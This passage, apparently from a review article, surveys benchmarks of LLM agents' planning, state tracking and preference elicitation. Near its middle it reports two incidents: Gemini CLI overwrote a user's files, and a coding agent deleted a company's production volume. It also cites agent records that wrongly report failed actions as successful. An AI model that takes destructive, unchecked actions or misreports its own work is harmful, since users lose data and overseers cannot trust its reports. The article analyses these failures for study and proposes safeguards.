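Miscounting is also the most likely explanation for the results of *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), which tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on a simplified version of Sokoban. Each puzzle is a corridor 5 to 100 squares long, with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between. To solve it, the model only has to repeat one move the right number of times. Accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and all three models failed almost completely on the longest corridors.

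In a January preprint, Monti and colleagues suggested a fundamental constraint on forward planning. Their published abstract gives a milder explanation, that errors accumulate when a model writes its whole answer in a single pass. For example, a model that loses count at 2 per cent of squares will get 60 per cent of 25-square corridors right and 13 per cent of 100-square ones. The models also did worse on vertical corridors, where each square is on a new line of text, which a general limit on planning would not explain. A general limit of 25 moves is implausible because GPT-5's longest valid plan in the study by Corrêa and colleagues had 1,729 steps.

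Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, tested planning and prediction separately in a grid world with doors, keys and balls. They gave each model all the rules and the coordinates of every object. One task was to predict where a list of moves would take the player, and another was to find moves that would take the player to an object. The paper's current version covers seven models, including several from 2026.

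| Model | Prediction, all | Prediction, 26 or more moves | Planning, all | Planning, 21 to 30 moves | Planning, more than 30 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 98% | 93% | 75% | 60% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 77% | 77% | 48% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 74% | 71% | 45% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 47% | 32% | 8% | 6% |

The two tasks used different grids, but the gap is large. The Claude models' written answers suggest a reason. The models worked out how far away the target was, proposed two straight runs joined by a turn, shifted the route if something blocked it, and gave the first version that looked clear. This method can't find a route that has to start by moving away from the target. It also explains why successful plans were almost as short as possible even on large grids, where a systematic search with limited time would be more likely to return long detours.

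In a third task, each model listed the intermediate goals of a mission, such as opening a door or picking up a key. When a program could add missing goals as it went, 76 to 89 per cent of the lists led to success, but only 36 to 72 per cent worked exactly as written. No list worked as written for missions with ten or more intermediate goals. The models usually identified what the mission required but left out practical steps, such as opening a door along the way. Part of the shortfall arises because, by convention, the program expects a final instruction to put down anything the player has picked up.

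### Why the results conflict

Newer models explain part of the difference. The newest models Kokel and colleagues tested were o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and the GPT-oss models, which are all older than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But DeepSeek R1 solved 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, while in Kokel and colleagues' test it listed the possible actions correctly only 5 per cent of the time. Some of the difference must therefore come from the tests themselves.

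One such difference is how many tokens the models could use to reason. Kokel and colleagues capped most answers at 1,000 tokens and those of the GPT-oss models at 4,000, while Corrêa and colleagues kept each provider's much higher default. DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 21 per cent on the question about possible actions, four times R1's score, probably because the cap cut R1 off before it could answer. Malek and colleagues used the default extended reasoning setting for their four strongest models, and they accept that more reasoning might let these models manage longer plans.

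Writing a plan also requires less than listing every possible action. A model that writes a 200-step plan has to find only one suitable action at each step, and it can often follow a simple procedure. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the stacks from scratch, which makes for a very long plan when there are hundreds of blocks. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a model can produce a long valid plan without knowing most of the other actions it could have taken.

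In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on the questions from ACPBench Hard. They used a statistical method from educational testing to infer underlying abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities explained the pattern better than one, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other.

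The ability to identify which actions are possible, what they change and where a plan fails improved with larger models and longer reasoning, so the low scores on possible actions may partly reflect the age of the models. A separate ability, identifying what can never happen and what must happen in every successful plan, barely improved. For seven of the eight models that could use notes properly, keeping notes on the states they had explored did not raise overall accuracy compared with ordinary written reasoning. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the biggest commercial models.

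### Planning a trip from a written request

TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, gives the assistant a request for a trip of three to seven days, written in ordinary language rather than PDDL. In the setting that *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes, the assistant has to look up the flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions itself. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) counts thirteen constraints that the itinerary must satisfy. Five are what *ATLAS* (2025) calls hard constraints, strict rules such as staying within the budget. The other eight are common-sense constraints, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant every night.

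GPT-4-Turbo originally produced an acceptable plan for 0.6 per cent of requests. Because one mistake fails the whole trip, a planner that met each constraint two-thirds of the time would do about equally badly if its errors were independent. Scores have since risen above 90 per cent:

| System | Setting | Trips that met every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Looks up the information | 0.6% |
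| *TriFlow* (2025), using GPT-4o | 180 validation tasks | 91.1% |
| *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) | Looks up the information | 91.7% |
| The same system | Receives the information | 94.4% |

Most of this improvement probably came from software around the language model. TriFlow used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that solved only 36 per cent of the small Blocksworld problems, but ran it in separate stages for retrieval, planning and up to eight rounds of revision. Developers also know the thirteen constraints in advance and can build a check for each. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) notes that the benchmark was soon solved by methods using a solver, a program that searches for a combination satisfying every constraint. It warns that such scores may not reflect practical use.

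Results from Natural Plan, a benchmark for arranging trips, meetings and calendars, give a better idea of what newer models can do alone. When it appeared, every model tested scored below 5 per cent on trips to ten cities. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash have saturated the benchmark without extra software. But the same paper observes that these tasks mostly involve choosing dates and places that fit together, and don't require the model to track how each action changes what it can do next. An assistant could choose the right flight and still cancel the old ticket too early.

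According to *TREK* (2026), TravelPlanner also doesn't test whether an assistant can identify why a trip is impossible or account for preferences that the user doesn't state. An assistant that booked the 6:00 flight could therefore get full marks.

### Planning within a model and supplying the model

Corrêa and colleagues gave each language model a complete and correct description of the world. Their results show that a model can find a plan when given such a description, but not that it could write the description itself from a request like "change my flight". That description would have to include how cancelling the outbound ticket affects the return.

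Less formal descriptions suggest how much this help matters. The questions in ACPBench Hard normally describe each domain in ordinary language and leave some rules implicit. The ferry questions, for instance, don't explicitly forbid sailing from a dock to itself. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL files, DeepSeek V3's average score rose from 39 to 47 per cent. In SokoBench, a classical planner helped GPT-5-mini only modestly, because the model still had to describe the corridor to the planner and often got its length wrong.

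The validator also kept the language models' mistakes from having consequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, but the score doesn't distinguish giving up from returning an invalid plan. An assistant that gives up can tell its user, but one with an invalid plan and no validator may start carrying it out and discover the problem halfway through. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan rather than an invalid one.

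An assistant might compensate by checking its own plans. Kambhampati and colleagues found that GPT-4 was bad at this, but the strongest models in LLM-BabyBench were much better at predicting the results of long action sequences than at planning them. Kimi-K2.5 found a working plan 75 per cent of the time on its first attempt and 95 per cent within three attempts. If it could tell which attempts worked, it would get most of that improvement without an external planner. In the flight example, though, the assistant would have to predict the effects of cancelling from what it already knew, and it might not know about the return ticket.

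## Whether assistants keep track of the world they act on

Even an assistant that plans well needs a correct description of the world to plan from. It must know the current state, such as whether flight B still has a seat, and predict what an action will change, such as whether cancelling the outbound ticket also cancels the return. An assistant can have either ability without the other. Models from 2026 did poorly on demanding tests of both, although much smaller models can learn to predict a single simple environment almost perfectly.

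### Two tests for a hidden world model

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two tests that use only a model's output. They apply to worlds with a finite number of states, where fixed rules and the history of actions determine the current state. The first test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The second checks whether, when two histories lead to different states, the model allows some continuation after one that it rules out after the other.

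The flight example gives three short histories, assuming that every booking succeeds:

| History | Resulting state | Can she cancel A next? |
|---|---|---|
| Book B, cancel A | Holds B | No |
| Cancel A, book B | Holds B | No |
| Book B | Holds A and B | Yes |

A model fails the first test, which Vafa and colleagues call compression, if it rules out cancelling A after the first history but allows it after the second. It fails the second test, distinction, if it gives the same answers after the first and third histories.

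Earlier researchers often checked only whether a model's next move was legal, which can miss large gaps in what the model tracks. Suppose flight B has one free seat in one case and two in another. Booking one seat is possible in both cases, so a test has to try two bookings in a row to tell them apart. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

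### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east, and the networks learned to predict the next direction without seeing a map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and the third from random walks. All three produced valid routes for new pairs of start and destination at least 96 per cent of the time, and the first usually found the shortest route.

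| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current location | Compression: same-state pairs treated alike | Distinction: real differences recognised | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

For the last column, Vafa and colleagues gave each turn a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by another legal turn chosen at random. The two networks trained on shortest routes seldom recovered from these detours. Even with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the first network's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. If its routes averaged about forty turns, about a third of them would have included a detour, so it may have failed on nearly every route that had one.

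The table also shows that a network may not consistently use the information a probe finds in it. A probe correctly identified the taxi's location in more than nine cases out of ten, yet the network treated most pairs of routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional slips do not explain these flaws, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate was much closer to the real one. Yet the network completed nearly every route with detours, so an incoherent map can evidently be good enough for a fairly demanding task.

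It probably coped better because its training routes included many inefficient turns. The same pattern appeared in Othello. A network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while one trained on synthetic games did well. The two networks had scored about equally on a probe and a test of legal moves. This suggests that records of bookings that went wrong may be more useful for training assistants than many more records of bookings that went smoothly.

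Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it allowed the same further clues after both sets in only 21 per cent of the pairs. The best of the eight models did so in 53 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

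### From orbits to forces

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a network to predict the positions of planets, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had learned Newton's laws from the orbits, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces correctly. Its predictions were wrong, and the formulas that best described them did not resemble Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

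The general method, called an inductive bias probe, resembles the two earlier tests. The researchers train a network on many small artificial tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. They then check whether it gives the same answer for inputs with the same state and usually gives different answers for inputs with different states. In Othello, the networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal rather than by where the pieces were. An assistant that grouped tickets by which actions were allowed would treat a refundable and a non-refundable ticket as equivalent, since the user can cancel either one. It would never attempt an impossible cancellation, but it could cancel a non-refundable ticket and lose the user the price of it.

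The navigation and orbit networks each learned from one kind of sequence and had no tools. Current assistants have learned from a vast range of text, can reason before they answer, and can look at a map. These results therefore can't show that current assistants lack a world model, but they do show that a long run of correct next steps is weak evidence of one.

### Predicting the effects of a tool call

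More direct evidence comes from tests in which newer language models simulate software by predicting how it will respond. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received the full state of a simulated service, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. Because the prompt contained the state, the test isolates the second ability, predicting what an action will change.

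When the call changed nothing, the models got the resulting state right 99 to 100 per cent of the time. When it changed something, they got it right 10 to 23 per cent of the time, or 19 to 25 per cent with extended reasoning switched on. A larger set, with 100 cases for each number of changes, gives a clearer view of the decline:

| Changes to the stored data | Lowest score of the seven models | Highest score |
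|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 81% |
| 2 | 22% | 39% |
| 3 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% |
| 7 | 6% | 24% |

The difficulty of a call depends only partly on how many changes it makes. All six models whose answers Liu and colleagues describe were right about a call that blocked ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar, because the ten changes followed one pattern. Calls that changed several unrelated fields were much harder.

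The scoring was also harsh. A prediction had to match the real result exactly, and some results included the time at which the program ran, which a model could not infer. In one case, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that would change but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds out. For the six models with published figures, fields of this kind appeared in 23 to 28 per cent of the failures with three or more changes, so they cannot explain the remaining three-quarters or so.

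The most relevant mistake for an assistant is missing a side effect. Some calls created a new record, such as a log entry, in addition to their main change. In the failed cases involving these calls, the models left out new records 68 to 79 per cent of the time. Four of the models also predicted the tool's reply correctly in at least half of their failures with three or more changes. A model could similarly predict that the airline will reply "booking cancelled" but not that the return flight will disappear.

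Some models contradicted the state in the prompt. In one case, the data listed a task as in progress, and the call marked it as completed. DeepSeek V3.2 predicted an error because the task was already complete, Gemini predicted that another task had to come first, and MiniMax M2.7 predicted that the task did not exist. In another case, three models rejected wildlife sightings because they treated valid latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. The models seem to have applied rules common in such software instead of following the code they were given. Liu and colleagues present these as individual cases and do not measure how often they happen.

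An assistant seldom has to predict the state of a whole database, because it can make the call and read the result. But it needs some prediction before an action it can't reverse, when failing to predict a side effect does the most damage.

### Learning a single environment

Training can produce far better predictions. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's next response as an agent acted in five text environments. They collected 40,000 records for each of the first three environments in the table below and 70,000 for the shop. For the tool environment, they used an existing set of 160,000 single tool calls. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the actual response exactly.

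| Environment | Best untrained model, with three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: household tasks | 77% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| SciWorld: school science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld: text adventures | 49% | 70.6% | 70.5% |
| WebShop: online shopping | 66% | 79.1% | 77.2% |
| StableToolBench: many different tools | 0% | 48.9% | 49.3% |

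A small model with the right training beat much larger models without it, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's score on the household tasks rose from 65 to 77 per cent when it was given only three examples, which suggests that part of the gap arose because Claude was unfamiliar with the environment's rules and wording.

The household result depended on favourable conditions. The simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of closed drawers, and only the agent changed that state afterwards. In the shop, the simulator had no such description and would have had to predict which products a search returns. A booking assistant has a similar problem, since nobody can give it a list of every seat that other travellers are about to buy.

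Li and colleagues also checked whether errors built up. They let agents complete tasks inside the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household environment, actions replayed from the Qwen simulator succeeded on average 96 per cent as often as agents working directly in the real environment. In the shop, the figure was 67 per cent. If each prediction is right 79 per cent of the time and errors are independent, ten in a row will be right only 9 per cent of the time, so many of the simulator's errors must have been harmless. For example, if a simulated search page lists the wrong third product, it doesn't matter to an agent that buys the first.

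The method in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, which trains one model both to predict and to act, also improved prediction. On 512 new cases from each benchmark, accuracy rose from 17 to 76 per cent in ALFWorld and from 19 to 74 per cent in τ² Bench, the customer-service simulation. The trained model described what would happen without reproducing details such as item numbers, so an exact-match test would have marked many good answers wrong. For a similar reason, *MemWM* (2026) rejects exact matching and word overlap as the main measure and instead scores the structured content of the predicted state.

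The 99 per cent result shows that a small language model can learn one well-defined world from enough examples, but not that it could predict an unfamiliar website. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this by training a model with 4 billion parameters on simulated services and testing it on services that were not in its training data. It predicted the resulting state correctly in 45 per cent of all cases, including those in which nothing changed, compared with 42 per cent for the best large model without extended reasoning.

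This kind of simulator is separate from the assistant, but it is not an explicit model, because its rules are in its own weights.

### When the world changes during a task

Knowing the current state is harder when something other than the assistant changes it. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in which something changes partway through. For example, an assistant has to buy the cheapest ticket, and the prices change before it pays. Other changes include closed routes, expired deadlines and failures that spread from one step to the next. Some tasks become impossible, and the assistant has to recognise this and tell the user. A program checks the final state of the solvable tasks, and another language model judges the impossible ones.

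Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 35.4 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2, the strongest model with public weights, scored 32.2 per cent, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 12.9 per cent. The best model stayed below 50 per cent even when a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. Hui and colleagues also tested four of the models without the mid-task changes. All four scored higher, and their ranking changed. A developer who chose a model by its score without such changes could therefore pick the wrong one for tasks where they occur.

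These scores don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because Hui and colleagues kept a task only if the change broke the original plan. The benchmark therefore leaves out the many trips that go as planned. Developers have also released newer models since the test.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts and identified three common mistakes. The first is acting on an outdated state, which they call "a dominant failure mode", though they do not report how many failures it caused. In one attempt, a model kept trying a route after it had closed, repeating nearly the same call without checking what had changed. The second is misreading the cause of an error, for example by correcting the format of a request that a new policy had forbidden. The third is adapting the plan and then stopping without checking that the new arrangement meets the whole requirement.

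An assistant can be told that its plan has failed and still not update its view of the world. An error message from the airline helps the user only if the assistant treats it as information about the seat. If the assistant instead assumes that it mistyped the flight number, it will try again and perhaps cancel ticket A in the meantime.

Training reduced these mistakes. A model with 4 billion parameters raised its success rate from 10.6 to 27.2 per cent after it learned from examples of successful attempts and then practised on similar tasks. Hui and colleagues had edited the examples to show how to diagnose the failure, refresh the state and check the result. Before the practice stage, the model scored 25.1 per cent with edited examples and 23.1 per cent with unedited ones, so the editing added little to its success. But the editing cut the number of tool calls from about 33 per task to 15.

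### When the record is wrong

An assistant has only its record to show what it did earlier, and that record can list a failed action as successful. The source data for one experiment in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) contained such errors, which arose without any interference. Agents declared 1,074 planning tasks finished, but in 393 of them (37 per cent) the saved plan contained a wrong entry that a tool had confirmed as set.

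Harnesses that summarise or repair a record may remove such errors so that the model does not copy them. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when the record looks clean but the world still contains the error. Their agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers froze 319 tasks after an agent had saved a wrong entry. They restored each task four times, with the same wrong entry in the grid but a different record each time, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured how many of the next three unfinished squares, or two if only two remained, ended up correct.

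| Record shown to the model | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original record, including the error | 50% |
| Error replaced by a correct, completed step | 44% |
| Original record and a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Original record and a note giving the error and the right entry | 66% |

The cleaned record contained the right entry, but it also implied that the square was finished. A model that only copied from the record would have done better with this version than with the original. The tested model did worse, and more of the loss came from other squares than from the one with the false entry. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the loss on the other squares.

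The truthful note's advantage is less surprising because the note gave the model an answer, and most of the gain came from the square it named. A harness usually doesn't know the right answer, so it couldn't write such a note. The experiment also replaced the error with a false success instead of just deleting it, and it didn't test any real method of context compaction. The 6-point loss from the false record is therefore a warning about one kind of cleaning, not a measurement of what existing harnesses do.

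In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the world as well as the record. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, and stopped 65 tasks just after the agent had changed a database. They then either kept the change or undid it, and either kept the message reporting success or replaced it with an error message saying that nothing had changed. The same two models finished the tasks:

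| Message in the record | Change is in the database | Change is not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 49% of tasks succeed | 28% |
| Failure | 38% | 45% |

True messages helped the agents, while messages that falsely reported either success or an error made them do worse. In tasks where the agent had added a new entry, a false error message led Claude Sonnet 5 to add it again 51 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent after a true success message. In an airline booking, this mistake would make the customer pay for two tickets. The error message was more explicit than the success message, which may explain part of the effect. But the pattern was clear in six of the eight models, from four companies, that Pakhomov and colleagues eventually tested.

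The models often seem to have detected when a message reported success but the change was missing. They repeated the request in 53 per cent of these cases, compared with 10 per cent when the change was there. Even so, they finished only 28 per cent of the tasks with a false success message. In the flight example, the harness would work better if it kept the line "booking B failed" instead of removing it.

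### Two incidents

Failures of both abilities have destroyed real data. In July 2025, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, to move his files into a new folder. The assistant went ahead as though the folder existed, but it had never been created. On Windows, moving a file into a missing folder can instead rename the file to the folder's name. According to the user, each file overwrote the one before it.

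The assistant was wrong about the current state of the disk, and listing the disk's contents after trying to create the folder would have corrected it. The mistake destroyed files only because the assistant also had permission to run commands that overwrite them, and nothing made a copy first. If the move command had refused to overwrite files, the same mistake would have produced an error message on the second file. Rollback could have restored the rest.

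In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a production volume, the storage that held the company's live data, because it assumed the deletion would affect only a test environment. The agent was wrong about the effect of its action, a mistake it could have made even with a perfect list of the company's volumes.

Here too, the agent's false belief caused harm only because its credentials worked on production and no person had to approve the deletion. If the credentials had covered only the test environment, the service would have refused the request. Even with the broad credentials, there would have been no harm that day if the agent had known what the deletion would do. Limiting the credentials has the advantage of protecting against false assumptions that nobody has thought of yet. A correct world model also helps inside the test environment, where the agent needs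 permission to delete things and can still delete the wrong one.

The agent's assumption is harder to establish than the deletion. After an incident, people often ask the agent why it acted as it did, and it may reply that it guessed and should have checked. It generates this answer afterward, from its record and a question that usually implies blame. The explanation may be right, but a model could give the same one whatever had led to the command.

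Logs are better evidence because they show which files the agent had read, whether it looked up the scope of the deletion, and any reasoning it wrote before it acted. An experiment like that of Pakhomov and colleagues would be stronger still. Investigators could restore a copy of the system from just before the deletion, add a line to the record saying that the volume holds live data, and run the agent many times with and without that line. If the agent usually deletes the volume when the line is missing and stops when it is present, the missing fact mattered. If it deletes the volume either way, the cause lies elsewhere, whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

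## Whether assistants find out and respect what the user wants

Even with a good plan and an accurate view of the world, an assistant will avoid the 6:00 flight only if it finds out that the user won't leave before 8:00. It could infer that limit from her earlier bookings, or it could notice that it doesn't know when she is willing to leave, and ask. It would also have to adjust if her preference changed, and keep to the limit until the task was finished. The best agents of 2026 infer preferences from past behaviour fairly well, but by default they seldom ask about what they can't infer.

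### Inferring and asking

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures inferring what the user wants separately from asking. Its 130 tasks take place on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, whose past activity is recorded in a log of 3,051 events. The agent receives the whole log and can also send Jordan questions, which a language model answers.

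Every request leaves out some details. "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" omits the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. The agent should find the restaurant in the log, which shows where Jordan usually books, but it has to ask about the time and the number of guests because the log doesn't contain them. Human reviewers checked where each missing detail could be found. For details that only Jordan knew, they chose values that differed from the app's defaults where possible, so that an agent would rarely get them right by leaving the defaults unchanged.

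In the table, recall is the share of details known only to Jordan that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that obtained a new detail of this kind. Repeated questions and questions the agent could have answered from the log lower precision.

| Agent | Tasks fully right | Operations completed | Details in the log right | Details only Jordan knew right | Recall | Precision |
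|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 92% | 76% | 51% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 83% | 74% | 42% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 79% | 69% | 40% | 24% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 86% | 73% | 39% | 16% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 78% | 68% | 33% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 80% | 68% | 21% | 11% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26% | 78% | 62% | 29% | 21% | 71% |

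Claude Opus 5 completed 92 per cent of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got everything right in only 48 per cent of the tasks. Kimi K3 asked for 16 per cent of the details that only Jordan knew but got 39 per cent of them right, so some of the correct details must have been lucky guesses. These last two figures are averaged in slightly different ways, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

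Ning and colleagues also read failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Sometimes the agent recognised that a detail was missing and guessed it anyway. In its written reasoning, Qwen often considered asking the user and then settled on a guess. At other times the agent never treated the detail as a choice. One agent, told to book a round trip but given no dates, left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged.

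Giving the agent more history did not make it ask better questions. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events from the log raised its score on details in the log from 35 to 63 per cent, and adding the rest of the log did not raise it further. But its recall fell from 34 to 21 per cent as it received more of the log. A detailed record of the user may make an assistant more likely to guess things that the record doesn't contain.

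### Encouraging questions

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent to ask. Ning and colleagues had the agent look for gaps that the log couldn't fill and ask about them before each task. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26 to 85 per cent, and it got 54 per cent of the tasks fully right, more than Opus 5 did by default. But its precision fell from 60 to 43 per cent. By these figures, it made about one unnecessary request per task, up from one in every seven tasks.

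Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a mistake does. With the earlier invented values for interruptions and unwanted bookings, Sonnet's extra correct results would be worth about 7.3 per task to the user, and the burden of its extra messages would be about 2.3. If she could easily undo a wrong booking, the extra correct results would be worth only about 2.2, so the questions would no longer be worth asking.

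A different prompt had less effect in *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. The prompt required the model to declare before every step whether it was uncertain enough to consult the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent an average of 7.5 messages per completed travel task, up from 4.5, but its score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. Llama 3.1 70B finished only 23 per cent of the travel tasks, down from 96 per cent, because it used up its message allowance on questions. The models were older than those on the simulated iPhone, and the benchmark included some preferences that no direct question could uncover.

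Older and smaller models did much better in a benchmark from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025). A simulated user with up to three hidden preferences asked for advice, and the assistant could ask the user ten questions. When the user had three hidden preferences, the four models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, succeeded 87 to 93 per cent of the time on medical questions but only 17 to 50 per cent of the time on shopping questions.

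The order of the questions mattered. In one case, a user who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini started with general questions and asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about Indian regions and their dishes, and did not ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

The test was easier than booking a flight in two ways. The assistant had to ask a question on every turn, so it never had to notice that it needed to ask. It also gave a complete answer after each question, and the conversation ended in success as soon as one answer satisfied every preference. The assistant therefore had up to ten attempts, while one that books a flight usually gets one.

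*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the user's preferences harder to discover. Its simulated traveller starts with a vague request and reveals what she wants gradually and indirectly. For example, she might mention her packed schedule instead of asking for a direct flight. If the conversation makes no progress for several turns, she volunteers a randomly chosen preference. Of the 11 models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences. It learned 26 per cent of all the preferences by asking and another 8 per cent because the traveller volunteered them. Qwen3-8B learned more from what she volunteered than from its own questions.

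When the models could choose only one option for each booking, GPT-4o scored highest, with 0.33 out of 1. When they could offer several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o scored 0.71, although it had uncovered 15 per cent of the preferences. A shortlist can therefore make up for many questions the model didn't ask, as long as the user can pick the right option.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

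*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often don't yet have the preferences an assistant asks about. Someone buying her first hiking boots can state her size and budget, but she can't answer a question about lug depth, which affects the terrain she can safely walk on, if she has never heard of it. She forms that preference during the conversation, and only if the assistant helps.

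Saracay and colleagues borrow from economics the distinction between search, experience and credence features. An assistant can learn a user's preferences about search features, such as price, just by asking. For experience features it must show examples, because buyers recognise what they like when they see it. For credence features, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, it must explain the difference. An assistant that only asks questions will therefore learn only the user's preferences about search features.

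In a test of this idea, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. They stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after reading an explanation. People could evidently answer more questions with help, but the study did not test whether they would have stood by those answers or been happier with the sweater.

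The COSHOP benchmark uses 300 simulated shoppers looking for clothes, films or books. Each has a target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The shopper becomes aware of a feature only when the assistant brings it up with the right kind of help. After at most five turns, the assistant recommends five items and the shopper picks one. The pair succeeds if that item is the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94 per cent of the time when it was given every preference at the start, and 28 per cent when it had to learn the preferences through conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57 per cent of the time when questions alone could uncover everything, and 28 per cent when some features needed examples or explanations. Across all five models, the best result in any product category was GPT-5.2's 56 per cent for clothes. Models generally did better with full preferences, but GPT-4.1-mini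 did worse with them on films and books than it did in conversation. In nearly half of those full-preference runs, it kept searching and never recommended anything.

The models' instructions summarised the three kinds of feature, but no model offered explanations unprompted. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the shopper to confirm something she had already made clear. When two of the models were given the shopper's past ratings, their success rates and the share of her preferences revealed both fell in all three product categories.

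The drop from 94 to 28 per cent probably overstates how hard it is to serve real shoppers. The benchmark sorts features by how often a customer chose them in the past, with some odd results. None of the 100 simulated film viewers can say whether they want martial arts until they have seen examples, and all 100 readers need an explanation before they can have a preference about the author. Most real people could answer both questions immediately. The program that interprets the assistant's questions also identified only 74 per cent of them correctly, so some good questions may have received no credit.

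### Preferences that change or can't be met

*ACCORD* tests four situations. The user may have a firm preference that she hasn't mentioned, or a flexible one. She may want something unavailable and name an alternative only after the assistant tells her so. Or information may trigger a preference, as when a runner learns from a product description that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates and decides she wants them. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

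| Preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | GPT-5.1, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Unstated and flexible | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Unavailable, with an alternative | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Triggered by information | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

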